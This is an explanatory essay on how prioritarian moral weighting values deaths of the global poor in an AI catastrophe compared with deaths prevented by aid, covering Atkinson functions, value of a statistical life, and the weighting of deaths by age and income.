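# How prioritarianism values the deaths of the global poor in an AI catastrophe

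## What is the question, and what is prioritarianism?

Prioritarianism is the view in moral philosophy that a gain or loss of well-being matters more the worse off the person is. Few people are worse off than the global poor, meaning people below the World Bank's international poverty line. So the view seems at first to give a reason to put aid (spending that prevents deaths among the global poor, such as on malaria prevention and vaccination) ahead of almost any other cause.

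The possibility of an AI catastrophe makes this less clear. An AI catastrophe is any event in which AI systems, or people using them, kill a large share of humanity, or all of it in the case of extinction. The global poor would be among the dead. The question is how much their deaths count on a prioritarian view, and how they compare with the deaths that aid could prevent.

### The dispute over AI risk and aid

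The argument has developed mostly around effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. In a 2026 newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer writes that the movement started with global poverty. Some members later began to worry about events that could cause human extinction, including superintelligent AI, and some of those argued that the loss of all future generations would far outweigh any short-term concern.

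Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* criticises the shift as a move from global poverty to AI doom, and points to 2016, when Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a priority area. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) attacks longtermism, the view that effects on the very far future matter most, for directing people away from those in extreme poverty now and towards those who may live in the far future. Singer (2021) is partly sympathetic, and warned in *The Hinge of History* that treating extinction risk as the overriding concern can shrink present problems "to almost nothing". Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* notes, in a discussion of pandemics, that money spent preparing for a future outbreak cannot also treat today's preventable diseases. This trade-off exists even if nobody cares about the far future.

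Defenders of work on AI risk reply that extinction would kill every poor person as well. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a version of this argument, that people don't need a theory about future generations to worry about something that will "kill them and everyone they know".

The reply is right that both kinds of spending could prevent deaths among the poor. But it doesn't show how many deaths a given sum would prevent through each kind, or how much each of those deaths should count.

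The same post roughly estimates the number of deaths averted by spending on AI risk. It supposes that $100 million a year for 30 years would cut a 10% risk of AI extinction by one hundredth of itself, to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that would avert 8 million deaths in expectation (the change in probability times the number who would die), at about $375 each. The post compares this with $4,500 per life saved through the charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator of global health programmes, so on these figures reducing AI risk is far cheaper per death averted. But a commenter under the post guessed that further donations achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars did. That would raise the cost to between $3,750 and $37,500 (illustrative arithmetic), a range that includes GiveWell's figure. These numbers are several years old and the assumed effect of the spending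 was little more than a guess, so they are useful mainly for showing how easily the comparison can change.

The two prices also differ in who benefits. The $375 pays for an expected life from all of humanity, most of whom are not among the global poor, while the $4,500 pays for a life in the places where GiveWell's charities work. Anyone who thinks helping the worse off matters more can't compare the two prices directly. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a hostile article, illustrates how much such weights matter. A funder of cancer research will give comparatively more to the cancers of older adults if it counts every life equally, and more to children's cancers if it counts years of life after treatment. The article treats this as an embarrassment for the whole enterprise. A milder conclusion is that people should state and defend their weights.

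Aid can also be defended without adding up benefits across people. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* asks the reader to imagine telling a desperately poor person, whose child may die of malaria, that the money for bed nets has gone to reducing the risk of extinction. Contractualism, the theory behind this exercise, holds that an act is wrong if it can't be justified to each person it affects. Contractualists compare claims person by person and don't let many small claims outweigh a large one. A donation that slightly lowers the risk of extinction improves each person's chances only a tiny amount, so no one has a strong claim to it, while the child at risk of malaria has a strong claim to the money for bed nets. Prioritarians can't use this argument because they add up gains and losses across people, and a tiny improvement for each of 8 billion people may come to a great deal.

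### What counts here

The comparison covers the deaths of people who are alive now or will soon be born whatever anyone does. It leaves out the loss of future generations, which is the largest part of the usual longtermist case and the part critics object to most. This makes reducing AI risk harder to justify, but it brings the argument much closer to the terms critics prefer.

Another, more technical reason is that prioritarianism is clearest when the same people exist in every outcome being compared and only how well their lives go differs. Someone who dies in a catastrophe exists either way, but has a shorter life than they would otherwise have had. Prioritarians disagree about how to extend the view to people who are never born, since they have no life to assess.

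### Prioritarianism as a sum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard definition. Each person has a number, w, for lifetime well-being: how well that person's whole life goes, on a scale that allows comparison between people. A utilitarian judges an outcome by the unweighted sum,

w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N,

in which a unit of well-being counts the same whoever has it. A prioritarian first puts each person's number through a transformation function g and then adds:

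g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N).

The function g always rises, so other things equal, it is always better if someone's life goes better. It also flattens as it rises, so each further unit of wellbeing adds less than the one before, and this flattening is the only difference between the two views.

The example that made the view well known comes from Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, his 1991 lecture at the University of Kansas, and Parfit took it from another philosopher, Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines that he has two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to the city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Parfit puts numbers on it:

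| | First child | Second child | Unweighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

In the suburb, the first child gains five units and the second loses one, so the unweighted sum favours the suburb. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, although the benefit is smaller, because that child is worse off. Parfit called this idea the Priority View and distinguished it from a belief in equality. He compared being badly off to being high on a mountain, where people find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. On the Priority View, a benefit to a badly off person likewise has extra weight because of that person's own level, whether or not anyone else is better off.

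Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that a disaster that brings the better off down to the level of the worst off is in one respect an improvement, even though it helps nobody. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians escape it because they count the deaths of the rich as further losses. Those deaths also don't change the size of a poor person's loss. Once the outcome is known, the death of a poor woman of 30 in an extinction event counts as much as her death from malaria at the same age would, if she would otherwise have had the same life in both cases.

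### How much priority?

The definition doesn't say how sharply g flattens. Parfit thought that no principle could settle this and that people must use their judgement. To make the judgement explicit, writers often use a family of functions that takes its name from the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with g(w) = ln w when γ = 1.

The priority parameter γ (gamma) sets the strength of the priority. The first formula would divide by zero at γ = 1, so the logarithm replaces it there, because the rest of the family approaches that curve as γ nears 1. At γ = 0 the formula returns w unchanged, so the sum is unweighted. Above zero, a small gain to someone at level w gets a weight of w^(−γ). Someone at half another person's level therefore gets twice the weight if γ is 1, and four times the weight if γ is 2.

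The next table illustrates the formula with Parfit's numbers for the two children. Values can be compared only within a row, because each γ has its own scale.

| γ | Second child, 9 to 10 | First child, 20 to 21 | First child, 20 to 25 | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Suburb |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.049 | 0.223 | Suburb |
| 2 | 0.0111 | 0.0024 | 0.0100 | City |

One unit counts for about twice as much for the second child as for the first when γ is 1, and for more than four times as much when γ is 2. At γ = 1, helping the first child, in the suburb, is still better, because that child gains five units and doubling the weight on the second child's gain isn't enough to make up the difference. Helping the second child becomes better once γ rises above about 1.9. So a sincere prioritarian can still favour the better-off child, and giving priority to the worse off doesn't by itself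 settle the choice between aid and work on AI risk either.

Some views always put the worst off first. One is leximin, under which the smallest benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any benefit to any number of better-off people. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry shows how extreme this is with a pill that could either stop one man's occasional headaches from getting slightly worse or cure a serious chronic illness in thousands of people who are just a little better off than he is. Leximin favors giving the pill to the man, whereas prioritarianism with any fixed γ favors curing the others if there are enough of them.

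The Atkinson form has a weakness that matters for early deaths. It requires w to be positive, so anyone using it must fix the zero level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. When γ is 1 or more, g also falls without limit as w approaches zero, so a very short life can outweigh everything else in the sum.

Nobody knows whether a catastrophe will happen, and prioritarians differ on how to handle that uncertainty. Ex post prioritarians apply g to each person's lifetime well-being in each possible outcome and then take the expected total, while ex ante prioritarians apply g to each person's expected lifetime well-being.

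### Priority and the diminishing value of money

Prioritarianism is easy to confuse with the more familiar idea that an extra $100 usually does more for a poor family than for a rich one. Utilitarians accept that idea, and it gives them a strong reason to send money to the poor, but it is about how much money improves people's lives. Prioritarianism is about the moral importance of well-being itself, which Parfit said declines as people become better off, just as resources bring less well-being as people get richer.

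Suppose, for illustration, that $100 gives a poor farmer half a unit of lifetime well-being and a banker a tenth of a unit. The unweighted sum favours the farmer by five to one. If the farmer's lifetime well-being is 20 and the banker's is 80, prioritarian weighting with γ = 1 multiplies that advantage by roughly four, to about twenty to one. The factor of five depends on how much the money helps each person, and Parfit noted that resources sometimes do more for people who are better off. The factor of four comes from the moral view itself, so it would remain even if the farmer were harder to help.

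The distinction prevents double counting when we value deaths. Any extra weight on poor people's well-being has to come from how badly their lives go. How cheaply money can help in poor countries is not a further reason for that weight, because the low cost per life saved already reflects it.

The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is a separate view at all. If we define a new measure of well-being equal to g(w), the prioritarian total becomes an ordinary utilitarian total of that measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we have to choose the measure of well-being first, on its own merits, and only then ask whether to simply add it up or give extra weight to lower levels. This seems right, but it means that a value of γ means little until we know what a unit of well-being is.

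### Two effects on a poor person's death

Under prioritarianism, the value of averting a death is g of the life the person would have had minus g of the life cut short.

Two people die at 30, one in a rich country and one in extreme poverty. The poor person could probably have expected fewer further years, and less well-being in each of them, because of illness, hunger and hard work. So the poor person loses less well-being by dying. This smaller loss reflects the effects of poverty and doesn't imply that the person is worth less. But if we add up well-being without weighting it, only the size of the loss matters, so the poor person's death counts for less.

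Prioritarianism adds a second effect in the opposite direction. The poor person's 30 years have also gone worse, so the loss falls on someone at a lower level of well-being, where g is steeper and each lost unit counts for more. Which effect is larger depends on γ and on how the part of life already lived compares with the part lost to death.

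## Does a poor person's death count for less or for more?

A poor person's death can count for less or for more than a rich person's, depending on the priority parameter γ. If the two die at the same age and would otherwise have lived equally long, the poor person's death counts for less when γ is below 1, the same when γ is 1, and more when γ is above 1. If the poor person would otherwise have died younger than the rich person, γ has to be somewhat higher than 1 before the poor person's death counts for more.

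### Deriving the break-even point

Suppose, to keep the mathematics simple, that every year of a person's life contains the same amount of well-being, u units. Someone who dies at age a has a lifetime well-being of ua. If they would otherwise have lived to age L, they would have had uL. The value of averting the death is therefore

g(uL) − g(ua).

With the Atkinson form of g, both terms contain the factor u^(1−γ), and taking it outside gives

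u^(1−γ) × [L^(1−γ) − a^(1−γ)] / (1−γ).

The expression after the multiplication sign is always positive and depends only on γ and the two ages. How well the person lives, u, affects the result only through u^(1−γ). A higher u therefore makes the death count for more when γ is below 1, because the exponent is positive, and for less when γ is above 1, because the exponent is negative.

At γ = 1, g is the logarithm and the value is

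ln(uL) − ln(ua) = ln(L/a).

Here u cancels out because logarithms measure proportional change, and anyone, rich or poor, who dies at 25 instead of 75 loses two thirds of the lifetime well-being they would have had.

If two people have the same a and L, the poor person's value divided by the rich person's is (u of the poor person ÷ u of the rich person)^(1−γ).

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a poor person has 4 units of well-being a year and a rich person has 8. Both are 25, and both will live to 75 unless something kills them now. The poor person's lifetime well-being is 100 if they die now and 300 if they don't. The rich person's is 200 or 600. In the last column of the table, the poor person would live only to 65, which gives a lifetime total of 260.

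| γ | Poor person's death | Rich person's death | Ratio of poor to rich | Ratio if the poor person would live to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 | 2 | 1.85 |

If both would live to 75, the poor person loses the units between 100 and 300, and the rich person loses those between 200 and 600. Both lose the units between 200 and 300, so the comparison depends on the 100 units that only the poor person loses (100 to 200) and the 300 that only the rich person loses (300 to 600). The unweighted sum counts these as 100 and 300. At γ = 1 the two losses are worth the same, because going from 100 to 200 and going from 300 to 600 are both doublings. When γ is above 1, the poor person's 100 units are worth more than the rich person's 300.

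The break-even point stays the same however poor the poor person is, but the ratio changes. If they had 0.8 units a year instead of 4, their death would count for a tenth as much as the rich person's at γ = 0 and ten times as much at γ = 2, but the two deaths would still count equally at γ = 1.

A shorter life expectancy makes the poor person's death count for less, because they have fewer years to lose. At γ = 1 their death counts for 13% less than the rich person's, and the break-even γ rises to about 1.2. Life expectancy matters less when the gap in well-being is wider, because each increase in γ then raises the relative weight of the poor person's death by more. A person with 2 units a year who would live only to 65 has a break-even γ of about 1.1.

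### Past poverty and future poverty

The example assumes that each person stays equally poor or equally rich for life. But people's circumstances change, and a poor past has the opposite effect from a poor future on how much a death counts.

*Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich, 2021) separates the effect of already being better off from the effect of having more to gain by surviving, assuming that people spend their income as they earn it. Under ex post prioritarianism, reducing someone's current risk of dying is less valuable if their past income was higher, because they are already better off and have no more to gain from surviving. It is more valuable if their current or future income is higher, because they have more to gain. Under an unweighted sum of wellbeing, past income makes no difference.

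In one variation on the example, the poor person has had 4 units a year until now but can expect 8 units a year from 25 to 75, perhaps because their country is growing quickly. Dying now would cut their lifetime total from 500 units to 100. This loss of 400 units is the same size as the rich person's, but it starts from a lower total, so the poor person's death counts for more at any γ above zero. It counts for about 1.5 times as much as the rich person's at γ = 1 and 2.4 times as much at γ = 2.

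Now suppose someone had a comfortable childhood, with 8 units a year, but has since become poor and can expect only 4 units a year from now on. Death would cut their total from 400 to 200. The rich person's total would fall from 600 to 200, which includes the same drop from 400 to 200 and another 200 units, so no value of γ can make the newly poor person's death count for more. At γ = 2, it counts for three quarters as much.

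The extra weight on a poor person's death comes from the bad years they have already had. Infants have had few such years, so their deaths need separate treatment.

### Why one weight per person gives the wrong answer

The weight w^(−γ) falls as lifetime well-being rises, so a loss as large as death can't be valued by multiplying the weight at the person's present level by the number of units they would lose. That method works only for small gains and losses. The poor 25-year-old is at 100 now, but the last year they would lose runs from 296 to 300, where, at γ = 1, a unit counts for only about a third as much as it does at 100.

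The next table uses illustrative numbers to compare the correct values at γ = 1 with those from the shortcut. The poor person's 50 lost years are split into decades, each with 40 units of well-being.

| Ages lost | Correct value | Value using the weight at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 35 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 35 to 45 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 45 to 55 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 55 to 65 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 65 to 75 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
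| Total | 1.10 | 2.00 |

The shortcut nearly doubles the value of averting this death. At γ = 2 it triples it.

This mistake is easy to miss because it doesn't affect the ratio in the simplest comparison. If the rich and the poor person both die at 25 instead of 75, the shortcut inflates both deaths by the same factor. The ratio is wrong when their full lives would have differed in length. If the poor person would have lived only to 65, the shortcut gives a ratio of 1.6 at γ = 2, but the correct figure is 1.85. Using the weight at the level each person would have reached in a full life gives a ratio that is too high, 2.1.

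The shortcut also distorts comparisons between deaths and smaller benefits. At γ = 2, averting the poor person's death is worth as much as giving one extra unit of lifetime well-being to each of about 600 people who would otherwise have had 300 units. With the shortcut, the number would be about 1,800.

Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, gives a similar warning about cost-benefit analyses that multiply monetary gains and losses by "distributional weights". These weights can approximate some forms of prioritarianism, but the approximation tends to get worse as the changes in people's income or health get larger. Death is a very large change, so it is safer to calculate the full difference in g.

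### The value of a statistical life

Governments usually value deaths differently, using the value of a statistical life (VSL) in cost-benefit analysis. The VSL is the rate at which a person would trade money for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If someone would pay $50 to reduce that risk by 1 in 100,000, their VSL is $50 × 100,000, or $5 million. This figure applies only to small risks and is not the price of a whole life. Hammitt and Treich note that typical estimates are far higher than people's wealth, so people could not pay that much to escape certain death.

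Richer people have a higher value of a statistical life (VSL), partly because they can afford to pay more to reduce their risk of death. Governments mostly avoid valuing their richer citizens' lives more highly by using a single figure for everyone in the country, but the problem remains in comparisons between countries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, used a lower value of life for poor countries than for rich ones in its second assessment report. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) describes this as one of the most debated points in the report's socio-economic chapter.

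Adler and colleagues ask whether any method that adds up effects on people's well-being must have this bias towards the rich. In their single-period model, each person has some wealth and a probability p of surviving. The person's well-being is A if they survive and D if they die. Both can depend on wealth, even D, since people may care about what they leave to their heirs. Adler and colleagues assume that A is higher than D, and that an extra dollar is worth more to someone who lives than to someone who dies.

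The table gives the value of a small increase in p under each method. Here m is the well-being a person can expect from an extra dollar, and g′ is the slope of g.

| Method | Value of a small increase in p | Is it higher for a richer person? |
|---|---|---|
| VSL | (A − D) / m | Always |
| Unweighted sum | A − D | Always |
| Ex post prioritarianism | g(A) − g(D) | Depends on g, A and D |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | g′(pA + (1−p)D) × (A − D) | Depends on g, A and D |

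The last column compares two people with the same chance of surviving but different wealth. Extra wealth raises A by more than it raises D, so A − D is larger for the richer person. Reducing the richer person's risk therefore always has a higher value under the unweighted sum.

The VSL then divides the same difference by m. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person, so m is smaller and the VSL is higher still. Adler and colleagues show that, for small changes, cost-benefit analysis is equivalent to adding up well-being with weights that rise as m falls. In effect, it gives extra weight to the well-being of the rich, which is the reverse of prioritarianism.

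Under both prioritarian methods, the rich person's larger gain can outweigh the poor person's higher priority, or the reverse. The ex ante method gives each person a single weight, g′ at their expected well-being. This is legitimate here because a small change in p changes expected well-being, and therefore g′, only slightly.

### How well off are the dead?

The result for the prioritarian methods depends heavily on D, the level of well-being the model assigns to someone who dies.

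D may be a fixed fraction of A. Adler and colleagues find in a footnote that ex post prioritarianism then values risk reduction equally for rich and poor if g is the logarithm, and more highly for the poor if g(x) = −1/x. These are the Atkinson curves for γ = 1 and γ = 2. The worked example fits this case, because a person who dies at 25 has had a third of the well-being they would have had by living to 75, whatever their income, so D is a third of A for both people.

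The fixed fraction also makes the choice between the two prioritarian methods less important here. If D is the same fraction of A for everyone, and everyone has the same chance of surviving, then expected well-being is also a fixed fraction of A, so the ex ante and ex post formulas give the same ratios between rich and poor.

Another option, common in the literature because it is simple, is to set D at zero for everyone. The ex post method then always gives a higher value to the rich person's survival, however sharply g flattens, because death brings both people down to the same level and the rich person loses everything the poor person loses and more. Atkinson curves with γ of 1 or more have no finite value at zero and can't be used here, which rules out the values of γ at which the poor person's survival could count for as much as the rich person's.

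The ex ante method gives a different result when D is zero. It bases the weight on the person's expected well-being, which is well above zero for someone with a good chance of surviving. A poor person's expected well-being is lower than a rich person's, so the poor person still gets some priority. Adler and colleagues show that, in this case, rich and poor count equally when g is the logarithm, and the poor count for more when g is more sharply curved than that.

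They also consider a case outside their standard assumptions, in which surviving adds the same number of units of well-being to everyone, rich or poor. This might be reasonable for people who can insure themselves so well that an extra dollar is worth the same whether they live or die. The unweighted sum then values saving the rich and the poor equally, and both prioritarian methods value saving the poor more at any γ above zero. The VSL is still higher for the rich. The poor person with improving prospects is an example, having 400 units to lose, the same as the rich person.

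For people who have been poor all their lives and would have stayed poor, the fixed fraction seems the most sensible of these assumptions. Setting D at zero in a one-period model treats a person who dies at 25 as if their 25 years had never happened, and prioritarians who care about lifetime well-being have good reason to reject that. This does mean that the claim "prioritarianism favours saving the poor" always needs further conditions to be true. Of the methods Adler and colleagues study, only ex post prioritarianism can value everyone's survival equally under their standard assumptions, and only in special cases such as the logarithm with a fixed fraction.

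### What happens with real incomes?

Hammitt and Treich describe a simulation based on incomes and death rates in the United States. It measures the well-being in a year of life as ln(income) − ln($1,000), where $1,000 is an estimate of subsistence income, so a year on $10,000 is worth 2.3 units and a year on $100,000 is worth 4.6. Ten times the income brings only twice the well-being, the same proportion as in the worked example.

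This also shows why the VSL differs so much between rich and poor people. In this illustration, if the two people are otherwise alike, the one on $100,000 has twice as much well-being to lose and values an extra dollar a tenth as much, so that person's VSL is twenty times as high.

The simulation divides Americans into five income groups and gives the poorer groups higher death rates. At age 40, the VSL of the richest fifth is about 30 times that of the poorest fifth. On the unweighted sum, the rich count for 2.5 to 3 times as much as the poor at most ages. With γ = 1, this ratio is between about 1 and 1.5. The rich still count for slightly more partly because they can expect to live longer, as in the last column of the worked example. With γ = 2, the ratio is between about 0.5 and 0.7, so the poor count for more. The choice of γ matters more than the choice between the ex ante and ex post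 methods.

Adler uses a similar simulation to compare policies. Each policy reduces the risk of dying this year by an average of 1 in 100,000, and everyone pays the same amount towards it. One policy spreads the reduction evenly across the population, and another gives all of it to the poorest fifth. The figures are the highest average cost per person at which each policy is still worth having.

| Method | Risk reduction spread evenly | Risk reduction for the poorest fifth |
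|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis with VSL | $91 | $15 |
| Unweighted sum | $48 | $32 |
| Ex post prioritarianism, γ = 2 | $78 | $98 |

The useful comparison is within each row, because the methods also differ in how they value the money people pay. Under cost-benefit analysis, the policy for the poorest is worth about a sixth as much as the even one. Under the unweighted sum it is worth two thirds as much, and under prioritarianism with γ = 2 it is worth about a quarter more. According to Adler, this is because at this γ the extra priority for the poorest outweighs their smaller gain from surviving.

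Neither simulation includes people in extreme poverty, and the results don't automatically apply to them. On the curve Hammitt and Treich describe, a year lived on $1,500 is worth 0.4 units and a year lived on $1,000 is worth nothing, so the answer for the global poor depends heavily on where the zero level lies.

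## How does the age at which people die change the weight?

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the deaths of children, because someone who dies young has had less well-being over their whole life than someone who dies later. If two poor people would otherwise both live to 65, but one dies at 2 and the other at 30, the child's death counts for 1.8 times as much as the adult's under the unweighted sum and 4.5 times as much at γ = 1 (illustrative arithmetic). When γ is 1 or more, the weight rises without limit as the age at death approaches zero.

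Age at death matters because aid to the poor and work on AI risk protect people of different ages. Malaria prevention and vaccination mostly save small children. An AI catastrophe would kill people of every age, although the poor among them would be younger on average than the rich.

### Four ways to count a person's years

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes four ways length of life could make someone better or worse off. The table applies them to a poor child of 2 and a poor adult of 30.

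| What counts | Who is worse off | If both would live to 65 | If both are about to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | People with fewer years left | The adult, with 35 years left against 63 | Neither |
| Years already had | People who have lived for less time | The child | The child |
| Total years | People whose whole lives are shorter | Neither | The child, with 2 years against 30 |
| A full life of about seventy years | People who fall short of seventy | Neither | The child |

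Bostrom finds it more plausible to count people's total years of life, and rejects counting the years they have already had. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition, and only one dose of a therapy. Each will die at 30 without the dose and at 50 with it. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time so far. Bostrom thinks the two claims are equally strong, or perhaps that the 20-year-old's is stronger.

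Prioritarianism about lifetime well-being also treats the two patients equally. Whoever gets the dose gains the years from 30 to 50, which at γ = 1 is worth ln(50/30), or 0.51. The values are equal only because both patients would otherwise die at 30. If both would die tomorrow without the dose, saving the 10-year-old would be worth 1.61 and saving the 20-year-old 0.92, because neither would otherwise get more years than they have already had. Bostrom's case is therefore no objection to giving extra weight to children whom malaria or a catastrophe would kill now.

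The table assumes that the child and the adult can expect the same total lifespan. But in poor countries, as Bostrom points out, high infant mortality gives newborns a shorter expected lifespan than young adults, who have already survived childhood. Measured by expected total years, a poor newborn is therefore worse off than a poor young adult even without a catastrophe.

Poor people are also worse off than rich people in that they have fewer years left to live, despite being younger on average. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. According to Bostrom, the gap is much smaller, but still exists, if we average the remaining years of everyone now alive.

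Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which a life is full at about seventy. This view would make little difference to the weight of deaths among poor children and young adults. It would mainly reduce the weight of deaths among old people, who make up a larger share of rich populations than of poor ones. Bostrom argues that people who hold the view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still value further years after seventy.

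### The fair innings argument

In health policy, the argument that fairness requires saving the young first is often called the "fair innings" argument, after a batsman's turn in cricket. The philosopher John Harris introduced it to public health in 1985. He proposed that everyone should have an equal chance to reach some threshold age, and that later years are a bonus, which society may withhold if necessary to help others reach the threshold.

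*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) shows that prioritarianism supports a version of this idea without the threshold. It uses a case from the philosopher Greg Bognar, in which a single drug could give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. The unweighted sum is the same either way. Saving the 20-year-old counts for about three times as much as saving the 70-year-old at γ = 1, and about nine times as much at γ = 2 (illustrative arithmetic), because ten years add proportionally more to a shorter life.

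The model divides each life into periods, such as years. In each period a person has some chance of surviving and, if they survive, receives and spends an income. Lifetime well-being is the sum of the person's well-being in every period they live.

Adler and colleagues then compare a younger and an older person who have the same income and the same chance of survival at each age. They prove that prioritarianism always gives more value to reducing the younger person's risk of dying, relative to the older person's, than the unweighted sum does. This holds for any g that flattens as it rises, and for both the ex ante and the ex post method. The older person can still come first if incomes rise steeply with age, because the older person may then have more well-being to lose, and prioritarianism may reduce that advantage without reversing it.

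Adler and colleagues also run a simulation of Americans aged 20 to 100. At γ = 1, the value of reducing a person's risk of dying falls with age but is almost the same at every income. They note that this fits the common opinion that the young should have priority and that wealth should make no difference.

Adler gives figures by age from a similar simulation. The prioritarian columns use the ex post method. Under each method, the value for a 60-year-old in the poorest fifth is set to 1.

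| Age | Poorest fifth, unweighted | Poorest fifth, γ = 2 | Richest fifth, unweighted | Richest fifth, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Under the unweighted sum, the death of a poor 20-year-old counts nearly three times as much as that of a poor 60-year-old, because the 20-year-old loses more years. At γ = 2 the ratio rises to about nine, because the 20-year-old has also lived far fewer years.

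Age can matter more than income. At γ = 2, a 20-year-old in the richest fifth has a value of 5.4, while a 40-year-old in the poorest fifth has a value of 2.9. The effect is stronger for small children. Suppose, for illustration, that a rich child would live to 75 with 8 units of well-being a year, and a poor adult would live to 65 with 4 units a year. If the child dies at 2 and the adult at 30, the child's death counts for almost five times as much at γ = 1 and nearly 14 times as much at γ = 2. Giving priority to the worse off can therefore mean giving priority to a rich child over a poor adult, and the deaths of children in rich countries would be among the heaviest losses in a catastrophe.

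### Deaths in early childhood

Neither simulation includes anyone under 20. The next table extends the calculation to young children, assuming that well-being is the same in every year of a poor person's life and that everyone would otherwise live to 65. It shows the weight of each death relative to a death at 30, using illustrative arithmetic.

| Age at death | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
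| Five years | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Two years | 1.8 | 4.5 | 27 |
| One year | 1.8 | 5.4 | 55 |
| One month | 1.9 | 8.6 | 670 |
| One day | 1.9 | 13 | 20,300 |

If γ is 1 or more, g has no lower limit as lifetime well-being approaches zero. A baby who dies at birth has a lifetime well-being of zero, so preventing that one death would outweigh preventing any number of adult deaths. At γ = 2, saving one day-old baby would be better than saving 20,000 people aged 30. This is very hard to believe, and someone can reject it while still caring a great deal about infant deaths.

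Adler and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has already survived the first period of life. They say this isn't a significant restriction, since a period can be as short as we like. That is true for their proof, which shows only that prioritarianism moves the ratio in favour of the young, but the size of the weight on newborns depends heavily on the length of the period. When γ is 2, the youngest death the model allows counts 55 times as much as a death at 30 if the first period is a year long, and about 20,300 times as much if it is a day long.

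At γ = 1 the weight rises slowly enough that babies don't dominate the total when a whole population dies. In a poor population with equal numbers of people at every age up to 65, all of whom would otherwise live to 65, children under 5 would make up 8% of the dead. They would account for 15% of the value of averting all the deaths under the unweighted sum and 27% at γ = 1. At γ = 2 the total has no limit, and almost all of it comes from the youngest babies.

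### Limiting the weight on newborns

The simplest remedy is to keep γ below 1, which makes g finite at zero. A death at birth then counts for about 3 times as much as a death at 30 if γ is 0.5, and about 13 times as much if γ is 0.9. But at these values of γ, a poor adult's death counts for less than a rich adult's.

Another option is to give g a floor, so that every life below a certain level of well-being counts as if it were at that level. With γ = 1 and a floor equal to five years of a poor life, deaths at birth, at 2 and at 5 would all count for 3.3 times as much as a death at 30. But then giving a dying baby four more good years would count for nothing, which no prioritarian should accept.

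Adding a fixed credit to everyone's lifetime well-being before applying g solves the problem without this drawback. The table shows the resulting weight of a child's death as a multiple of the weight of a death at 30. The credit is measured in years of a poor life, and the arithmetic is illustrative.

| Credit | At birth, γ = 1 | At 2, γ = 1 | At birth, γ = 2 | At 2, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
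| None | No limit | 4.5 | No limit | 27 |
| 1 year | 5.5 | 4.1 | 58 | 19 |
| 5 years | 3.8 | 3.3 | 13 | 9 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 6 |

The credit only slightly changes the comparison between rich and poor adults. For two 25-year-olds who would both live to 75, one with 4 units a year and the other with 8, a credit of five poor years raises the break-even γ from 1 to about 1.1. The size of the credit is arbitrary and makes a large difference when γ is 2, so anyone using the credit should show results for several sizes.

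Ex ante prioritarianism applies g to expected lifetime well-being, so it doesn't give unlimited weight to a baby who faces only a small risk of dying and can expect a long life. If the baby and a 30-year-old can both expect to live to about 65, they get the same weight. Reducing the baby's risk then counts for about 1.9 times as much as an equal reduction in the 30-year-old's, the same ratio as under the unweighted sum. The weight is still unlimited if the baby would otherwise be certain to die at birth.

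The philosopher Jeff McMahan challenges the assumption that death is worst for the youngest. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argues that the strength of an individual's interest in continuing to live depends partly on how good their future would be and partly on how closely they are connected to it psychologically, for example through memories, plans and character. A newborn has a great deal to lose but hardly any of these connections, so its interest in its future is weaker than an older child's or an adult's.

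We can combine this with prioritarianism by multiplying the value of averting each death by the strength of the connection. Suppose, for illustration, that the strength rises steadily from zero at birth to one at age 10. At γ = 1, a death at 2 then counts for 0.9 times as much as a death at 30, and a death at one month for only 0.07 times as much. At γ = 2, both count for about five and a half times as much as a death at 30. If the connection were weak but not zero at birth, a death at birth would still have unlimited weight, since any fraction of an unlimited weight is unlimited.

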